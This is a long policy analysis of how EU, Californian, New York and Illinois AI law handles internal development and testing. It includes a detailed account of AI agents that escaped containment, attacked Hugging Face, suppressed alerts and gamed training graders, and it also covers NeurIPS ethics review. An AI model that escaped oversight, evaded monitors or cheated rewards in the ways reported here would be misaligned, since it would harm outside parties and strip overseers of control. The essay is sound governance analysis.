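Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and scientific research under the EU's data protection law is a broad category that includes privately funded work and technological development. Purpose alone is an even poorer guide, because a developer whose AI system discovers a new way for models to learn could publish the discovery as science and then build next year's product on it.

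Testing raises a similar problem under Article 2(8). Pistillo reads that article as covering only the period before any internal or public use, but he accepts that it is unclear which activities belong to that period. A company that gives an unreleased model difficult tasks may be testing it, using it or both. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers have argued the Act's research exemption covers the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

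### A code that starts earlier than the law

The EU's Code of Practice takes a much broader view of when safety work should begin. On safety and security, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on sale. Independent experts drafted the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

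A company that signs must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it sells the model. If the company in the example sent its notice on 15 March, it would need the framework by 12 April, less than two weeks into training. In the framework, the company must specify when it will run quick tests, which it can define by date, by the amount of training completed or by who is about to get access. The company must also complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

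The most demanding clause lets a company proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Taken literally, this commits the company to stop training a model that looks too dangerous, and Anthropic gave up a similar commitment in February 2026. But each company writes its own definition of acceptable. Samwald and colleagues' list of what a company should do about an unacceptable risk includes keeping the model off the market, adding safeguards and assessing it again, but not halting a training run.

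This is hard to reconcile with an Act that excludes development before a model reaches the market. A voluntary code can show companies how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one where the law does not apply.

The most natural way to reconcile them is to look at the model's whole history once it reaches the market. The company must then show that it dealt with the risks of development, which is hard to do if it did nothing about them at the time. Pistillo makes a related distinction between whether the Act covers internal deployment and what a company must do, before release, about a model that the Act does cover.

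On this reading, a company has a good reason to start early if it expects to sell its model in Europe, but much less reason if it plans to keep the model to itself or has not decided. The Commission's AI Office normally receives the full report on a model only shortly before release, so it learns about most of the internal work after it has been done. In that report, the company must state how it has used the model to develop or test other models. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the following six months, including with help from other AI, which gives officials some warning about the next stage.

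### California's rules on internal use

In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature said that it wanted more transparency and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists developers' main duties under the law: publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before outsiders get access to it, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

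A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have to publish the framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

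California's law explicitly covers companies' internal use of frontier models, while European lawyers have to argue over whether theirs does. A company's framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also review its safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively in-house. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months, unless it proposes another reasonable schedule.

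The duty is clear, but the state has little power to act on what it learns. Nobody has to approve the internal use, and a model can do research for three months between summaries. The public cannot check the summaries because the California Legislature exempted them, along with incident reports, from the state's public records law.

Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell California about the Hugging Face breach, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

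The statute defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This fourth kind excludes deception during evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour.

The wording matters because a model can deceive its developer during a test that wasn't designed to elicit deception. If a company tells a model to try to deceive its monitors and the model succeeds, there is no incident to report. But suppose the company is testing the model's ability to find software flaws, and the model hides its activity from the monitors in order to leave the test environment. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception arguably doesn't apply, so the company may have to report. It would still have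 to decide that the model had deceived it and that the risk was materially higher, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could dispute both.

Excluding deliberate tests makes sense because companies should be looking for dangerous behaviour, and they might look less hard if every successful test led to a report to the authorities. But the exclusion should not cover a break-in at another company's servers, whatever the purpose of the test, because the people affected had no part in it.

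Under the AI laws in Europe and California, a company could have an unreleased model stolen and have no clear duty to report the theft as an incident. The European Commission counts a serious cyberattack on a model, or the theft of its weights, as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, but the duty may not apply to a model that only the developer's staff can use. California's law clearly covers models in internal use, but it treats stolen weights as a critical incident only when the theft results in injury, death or catastrophic harm.

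### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the state now uses revenue instead of computing power to decide which developers count as large.

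New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly companies must report incidents and in how they are supervised. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that companies must disclose incidents within 72 hours, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. That power could matter more than the deadline, because the office may be able to fill some gaps without waiting for the legislature. According to IRMI, the reporting form will include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Over time, the answers could show how much harm starts inside companies, but they won't cover near misses, since the form is only for incidents serious enough to report.

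The final act also exempts academic research and applies only to models developed or operated in New York. Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits.

Illinois's law, SB 315, broadly resembles California's and New York's and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company's staff did what its framework promised, while California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check this. But at the pace of progress METR has measured, AI could change a lot between annual audits.

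### Counting operations

The European and American computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and some models will fall between them. To know where its model falls, a company has to include training after the first run under both sets of rules. The Commission counts all the training that goes into a model, plus the computing used to generate artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. California's SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. New York should count the same way, since it adopted California's definition.

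Suppose the company in the earlier example follows its pretraining with two rounds of reinforcement learning, one before release and one after.

| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Further reinforcement learning after release | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

The model passes the European threshold ten days into pretraining. It passes California's threshold only halfway through the last round, after customers have started using it. If the company intended all three rounds from the start, California's duties could begin with the first round. If it had no such plan, it could release the model without the report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model. Nothing special happens to the model's abilities at 10²⁶ operations, and the final round might make it only slightly better at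 using spreadsheets.

A company can also get a capable model with much less computation by training it on the output of a larger one. The Commission counts the operations the larger model uses to write the training text, but not those used to train the larger model. If a small model is trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations on private text that took 2 × 10²⁴ to produce, its total is 6 × 10²⁴, which is under the European threshold even if training the larger model took 2 × 10²⁶.

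Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. If Kaplan counted operations as the statute does, most of that year's Claude models were not frontier models under California law.

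SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, because "most" implies that at least one of its models passed the threshold, and one is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But the required report on a new model and the duty to assess internal use apply only to frontier models. A company could build its best system with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and have to tell California less about it than about a weaker one that passed the threshold. Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models anyway, under its own policy, but a more secretive company would not have to.

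Europe's lower threshold covers more of these models, but better methods could bring them below that one too. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by 80% every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, below both thresholds. Lowering the thresholds would compensate for a while, but would also cover more and more developers with ordinary models.

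The Commission can respond by adjusting the threshold or by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk. Designation is fairer because it depends on what the model can do and how widely people use it, but for the same reason it usually comes late. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. The state legislature has acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

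Revenue is a steadier measure than computing power and harder to reduce through engineering. A revenue threshold also places the duty on a company before anyone knows which of its models will matter. But a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a dangerous model while earning almost nothing, and so avoid the rules for large developers.

Computing power is still the best trigger for a first notice but a poor trigger for later duties. A sensible law would keep a low computing threshold for the easy duty of telling the government about a planned training run, and base the more demanding duties on tests of the model and on how the company uses it.

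### The case for and against exempting research

The EU's AI Act leaves research out because, according to *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it should "respect freedom of science" and not undermine research and development. This argument is strongest for small projects. A doctoral student who trains a deceptive model on a few chips would gain nothing from writing a systemic-risk report, and might choose an easier subject if the law required one. Safety researchers often have to create bad behaviour in models before they can learn to prevent it, so a careless rule could burden them most.

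Supporters of an exemption can also point out that little is known at this stage. A legislature that regulates experiments has to describe the dangerous ones in advance, and such a description can easily cover far too much, as the American bill to ban superintelligence does. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a more cautious approach that starts with transparency and builds evidence for later regulation.

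But this argument against detailed rules does not apply to collecting information. California's approach depends on companies telling the state what happens inside them. A broad research exemption would cut off that information about research, where outsiders have the least evidence of their own. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model escaped containment, and that nobody in government can say how often it has happened elsewhere.

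Some research is also much more dangerous than other research. An unreleased model that improves its company's training methods may be more capable than anything on sale and have access to valuable code and enormous computing power, with fewer safeguards than a model released to customers. If someone stole it or it escaped during a test, it could harm people even though the company was still doing research. China instead requires review of risky work before it begins, although companies there mostly review their own work.

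REACH exempts scientific research on chemicals only if the laboratory keeps the quantities small and the conditions controlled. This suggests a better compromise for AI than exempting all research or none. A law could exempt research that uses less than a modest amount of computing, and larger projects if the model cannot reach outside networks or change the systems that train or monitor it. A company could still give its model more freedom, but it would first have to assess the risks and tell a regulator.

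Such a rule would affect almost no academic work and only a handful of companies, most of which already assess internal risks for California or under their own policies. The hardest part would be checking that a model is contained, because a company may wrongly believe that it is. The law should therefore require a report whenever containment fails, even if nobody is hurt and whatever the test was meant to measure.

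## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The trouble began during training and grew during internal testing, two stages that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's staff saw more, and in the six weeks before the break-in they had three good opportunities to stop the work, each with stronger evidence than the last.

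The evidence of what staff knew comes mainly from a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published by OpenAI on 26 August. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, also spent six days at the company studying how the agents behaved. Their review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so it can't confirm OpenAI's account of the early warnings.

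### Late May: a fault during training

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release, including one that later drove the attack on Hugging Face. It intended most of the agents to work separately, and many had no permission to use the internet. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking for it in a shared internal service. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet.

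Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of disallowed internet access. The people running the training could have paused it until someone closed the gap. A short pause would have meant losing some computing time and delaying the research, but no product depended on these models.

The agents were already doing something OpenAI had forbidden, which was warning enough even though the team could not have known that agents would attack another company in July. Collingridge's dilemma arises when nobody can yet see the harm, but in this case the warning was visible early and the difficulty was getting it to someone who would act on it.

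### 27 June: a decision to continue

A month later, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. On 26 June, agents in the test gained administrator control of the shared service. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.

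By the second warning, a month after the first, they knew much more than the team had known in May, and stopping would have been less disruptive. A test does not change the model, so OpenAI could have run it again later and lost little except time.

The staff's reasoning is not public, but the alert would have been easy to misjudge. A test in which agents are told to attack software will set off security alarms even when it is going as planned. Someone on call has to decide whether an attack is part of the exercise, perhaps without knowing what another team saw a month earlier.

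### 5 July: a repair and a restart

The agents used the shared service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders found unauthorised accounts the next day and realised that somebody or something had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker about it. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July.

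Stopping would have been least disruptive at this point, because the tests were already down. Keeping them off for another week would have delayed some results, and OpenAI could have used the time to find out why the agents kept trying to get out.

Instead, OpenAI repaired the software. It says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. By early July, people at OpenAI together had most of the information needed to keep the tests off, but those deciding whether to restart them did not have it.

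The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after the restart. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for help with the test. They reached some private data and copied internal code.

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not notice its agents' part in the attack until a new alert on 19 July led staff to investigate. They began shutting down the test that day, linked it to the intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

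Automated monitoring could have given OpenAI another chance to prevent the breach. The company already used AI to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI switched off safeguards that block dangerous actions so that it could measure the models' full abilities, but a monitor that only watches would not have interfered with that measurement.

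The tests were also less protected than OpenAI's products. In later experiments, adding the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems. These are OpenAI's own results, but they suggest the models were much more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in its products.

### Behaviour that training rewarded

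OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had sometimes earned rewards for similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to access it, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but the page offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the computer it was using and changed the time.

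Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. During at least one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system unrelated to their tasks. Unauthorised communication stayed about level overall, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

This does not prove that the rewards caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that they may have contributed. OpenAI also searched the old records with monitors it had improved after the breach, when it knew what to look for, so staff watching the same run in May would probably have found less. But a link to the rewards fits both how the training works and which tasks the agents discussed on the message board. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved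 task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

Such tasks can teach a model to cheat. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. An agent that honestly stops on an impossible task gets nothing. A cheat that works one time in 50 earns 0.02 points on average, so training favours the cheat over stopping.

Suppose the grader gives 0.3 points for stopping and reporting that the task seems broken. Stopping is then better than cheating. But if the grader cannot identify which tasks are broken, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task would also do better by giving up, since an attempt earns only 0.2 points on average. OpenAI wants models that keep working on hard problems, so it cannot fix the cheating just by rewarding them for stopping.

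Developers can intervene through their choice of rewards before they have a finished model to test. They can decide how to score a broken task before training starts, and they can watch for cheating during training. By the time the finished model is tested, it may have learned to cheat, and testers can only try to contain the behaviour. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task. It also plans to set limits for misbehaviour during training, which will determine whether staff contain the model at once, correct the problem during the run or fix it before the next one.

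The finding also makes the missed warning in May more serious. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI let the training continue, which left a security gap open and may also have taught the model to use it.

### The pause and the delay to Astra

After the breach, OpenAI stopped the test and much of its other work. It first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the model that led the attack. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says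 the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the US government it would delay the model's release.

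Fortune (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold. The delay is therefore the closest any company has publicly come to stopping work because its own framework required it. But the framework's role is unclear, because OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons for its changes, and some of the pauses began before it made its judgement about Astra. Outsiders cannot tell how much work the company would have stopped if the agents had not recently attacked Hugging Face.

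By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In a test based on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the attack, ran without its usual safeguards and tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never tried. That is a large improvement on a known problem, but a model can pass a test based on the last incident and still fail in a new way. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first judgement.

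### Having the power to stop

OpenAI could have interrupted its own work at any time, as it showed in late July, but in May and June its staff apparently had no clear rule for when they must do so. The August accounts describe several new requirements.

| Matter | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of reasoning | Covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests | Required in reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
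| Response to a serious alert | On-call staff judged whether to stop | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Authority | Not clear enough about who should act | Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |
| Isolation | Agents could reach a shared service that had internet access | Stronger isolation, with several barriers that do not depend on one another |

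The 30-minute rule makes the biggest difference because a test now stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June the test continued unless someone found a good enough reason to stop it. If the rule had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as one of the most serious, staff should have paused the test, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this default makes sense. If pausing a test costs $50,000 and a break-in at another company costs $20 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that it will prevent a break-in is above one in 400. If pausing a training run costs $2 million, the chance has to be above one in ten. A company that expects to pay only half of the damage would double both thresholds, so it would sometimes continue when pausing would be better for everyone. A fixed rule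 can correct for this, and it also means that a tired engineer doesn't have to estimate the odds at night.

One weakness of the rule is that OpenAI decides which alerts count as serious, and too many false alarms would tempt staff to ignore them or raise the threshold. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. More basically, the rule works only if an alert reaches somebody. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

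Rules for restarting tests matter as much as rules for stopping them. On 5 July, the tests had already stopped, and staff fixed the flaw they knew about. They could have prevented the breach if someone had been required to explain why the agents were trying to escape, and to check whether other teams had seen anything similar, before the tests restarted.

### Reporting duties and the breach

No regulator had a clear right to be told about any of this in time. KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to tell California about the breach. The state law has a clause on models that deceive their developers, but it is hard to apply here. The agents tried to alter records of their work, but OpenAI found that they were almost always trying to fool the automatic grader and seldom the human reviewers.

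If OpenAI had been required to report every failure of containment within 15 days, and the team had recognised the internet access as such a failure on 26 May, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 June, a month before the attack. California would still have lacked the power to halt the training, but writing the report would have forced OpenAI's leaders to learn about the problem.

The EU's AI Act may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Lawyers have also argued that the Act's research exemption applies, because the breach happened during a test.

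People familiar with the Commission's plans instead argue that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Bloomberg first reported and Stanciuc (2026) relays in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On this view, the company failed to deal with a risk it should have assessed, and the fact that the risk came from a test is no excuse.

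The lawyers seem to have the better case on the internal prototype, since a company can hardly break a risk-assessment duty that does not apply to the model. Their argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 by September. If Sol was already on sale in Europe in July, the company had to assess its risks, including those that arose during development, even if it was running another test on the model. The Commission could also argue that a test stops being protected research once it reaches other people's computers, although OpenAI never planned to test in real-world conditions.

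### Europe's inquiries

The Commission is also looking at Anthropic. During tests in 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. That case and Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in a British government test make it harder to attribute the Hugging Face breach entirely to a few bad decisions at OpenAI, since another leading company also failed to contain its models.

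Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that its first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the Commission, its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control.

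Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said it was still assessing their replies. It also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations in the EU. Its power to enforce these rules began on 2 August, about three weeks after the breach, so the companies may dispute whether it can punish them for what happened in July. The Commission could still use what it learns to demand changes to current models.

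### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November without waiting for a new AI law, after opening an investigation in September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a community. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and that OpenAI ignored warnings and misled the public about its safety.

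The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third at most. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but OpenAI had no duty to report them, so it alone decided which ones the public should know about.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own words give this claim some support. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says in the shorter post that they "should have". The difference matters in a lawsuit because "should" comes closer to admitting fault than "could", which describes a missed opportunity. Neither statement is an admission that anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

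OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta's choice of target may be unfair, but this defence is risky because, if every laboratory knew that agents could behave this way, OpenAI had more reason to expect the problem and prepare for it.

The fines may be small, depending on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, far less than the cost of pausing a large training run. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a much larger sum. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI end the practices and give up any profits from them.

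Such an order could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to stop a test whenever agents get past its controls, and to investigate before restarting. The order would come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach and would bind only one company, but OpenAI's managers could not waive it as they can waive the rules the company wrote for itself in August.

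## Impact statements and ethics review at publication

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's internal tests only after something had gone wrong. Researchers who submit a paper to a conference choose to show their work to outsiders, and the organisers can ask about possible harm before they accept it. The best-studied case is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference that received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (NeurIPS, 2025).

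### From statement to checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to have a section on the work's broader impact, including "possible societal consequences – both positive and negative". The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that they might reject one on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that this left it unclear how the statement would affect the decision.

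NeurIPS added an ethics review in the same year. Technical reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent the technically strong ones to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

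The separate statement lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) explains that the organisers replaced it in 2021 with a checklist on responsible research because authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist includes a question on whether the authors discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, though authors didn't have to use it for this discussion. By 2024 NeurIPS was also testing an AI assistant that checked authors' answers and suggested improvements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant*, 2024).

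### What ethics reviewers can do

Ethics reviewers mostly see a paper only if an ordinary reviewer or a more senior committee member has flagged it. They can comment on the risks and recommend changes, such as a fuller discussion, further experiments, a different dataset or limits on sharing the code. Like Stanford's panel, they only advise. NeurIPS (2026) tells them that the main programme committee alone accepts or rejects papers, and that it rejects for gross violations of the conference's code of ethics only "in rare situations". In past cases the conference gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

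The public figures become less informative over time.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Known outcomes on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not comparable | 13 reached the advisers | Four rejected, seven accepted on conditions |
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | One rejected, eight accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Rejection or conditions recommended for four |
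| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not reported |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not reported | Not reported |

The latest count of flagged papers comes from NeurIPS (2024). There seems to be no public count for 2025 or 2026, and the last clear count of rejections is from 2021. That year NeurIPS also rejected a paper from its separate dataset track, partly for ethical reasons. The four papers in the 2022 row came from the dataset track too, but *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) does not give the final decisions on them. It reports 500 flagged papers for that year, while NeurIPS (2023) later reported 474.

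More ethics flags do not necessarily mean more dangerous research, because reviewers disagree about what to flag. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the committees were responding to some real concerns, but each missed most of the papers the other flagged.

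The specialists also disagreed. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the rest. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers only because they thought them badly presented. Certain papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices went unflagged until the chairs found them late in the process by searching for keywords.

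Flagging keeps the number of ethics reviews manageable. If the 641 ethics reviewers of 2025 had each read five papers, the maximum that NeurIPS asked for in 2026, they could have given two reviews to about 1,600 papers, or 7% of submissions. Stanford's method, in which the panel reads every proposal its funder wants to support, would need far more people. But a problem that the ordinary reviewers overlook will probably never reach anyone trained to recognize it.

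### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt, then read the 361 shorter ones and judged that authors had opted out in 185 papers, or 10% of the total. Depending on how the ambiguous cases are counted, the figure ranges from about 7% to 11%. Authors opted out in a quarter of theoretical papers, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

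The average statement had 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. But in a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the great majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one.

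The researchers counted synonyms to see whether authors gave harm as much attention as benefit. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. The gap was wider between words related to "strength", which appeared in 60% of statements, and words related to "limitation", which appeared in 37%. The researchers themselves call this method crude. It misses, for example, the benefit described by an author who writes that a technique could help hospitals, because that sentence uses none of the listed words.

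Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements more closely. They put the papers in random order and sorted passages into themes that they developed as they read. They stopped after 300 statements, when they were learning little new, then went back to count how often selected themes appeared. One of the three researchers did the coding and all three met regularly to check it, so another team might have sorted some passages differently.

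Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of the statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% discussed the environment, and about 6% discussed jobs. Authors often treated efficiency as good in itself and did not explain who would benefit. As a result, many statements about "impact" were really about technical progress.

The statements varied widely in how specific they were, though the researchers did not quantify this. One team worked through the consequences of its method for parole decisions. Others named a field their work might affect but did not say how. Some teams mentioned only benefits, and others added a brief warning at the end. For example, one team noted that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses and that "our work is no exception". That is true, but the team did not say anything specific about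 its own method or commit to any action.

### Is submission too late?

The main objection to impact statements and ethics review at publication is that they come too late. By the time researchers submit a paper, they have collected the data, trained the model and obtained the results. The GPT-3 statement was unusually thorough, but it described a model that already existed. Many authors have also posted a preprint, a public version of the paper, before the conference decides whether to accept it. One team used preprints to analyse 35 of the 2020 impact statements before NeurIPS had published any of that year's papers. NeurIPS can deny such a paper a prestigious platform, but nobody can take back what others have already read and copied.

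NeurIPS rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021. The chairs decided that its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. The eight papers accepted on conditions were all finally accepted, so their authors were able to fix the problems in the time left. When the deadline is only a few weeks away, the process favours papers that need only small changes.

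Defenders of the requirement reply that researchers who know about a check at the end will plan for it at the start. A calculation with invented numbers suggests when this is likely. Suppose a team can replace a questionable dataset in two extra days before it starts, but must spend 30 days repeating its experiments if reviewers object after submission. Avoiding the dataset then saves time on average if the chance of an objection is more than one in 15. In the 2021 experiment, each committee flagged about one in seven of the papers that the other had flagged, so even an unreliable check could give researchers reason to plan ahead.

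But changing the research question might take the team three months, and a one-in-seven chance of losing 30 days would not persuade anybody to do that. The threat is also weaker in practice than in the example, because ethics reviewers often ask only for more discussion. A requirement at publication can therefore plausibly influence choices that involve little extra work and are covered by a clear rule, such as which dataset to use or whether to get participants' consent, but it is much less likely to stop somebody from building a better face generator.

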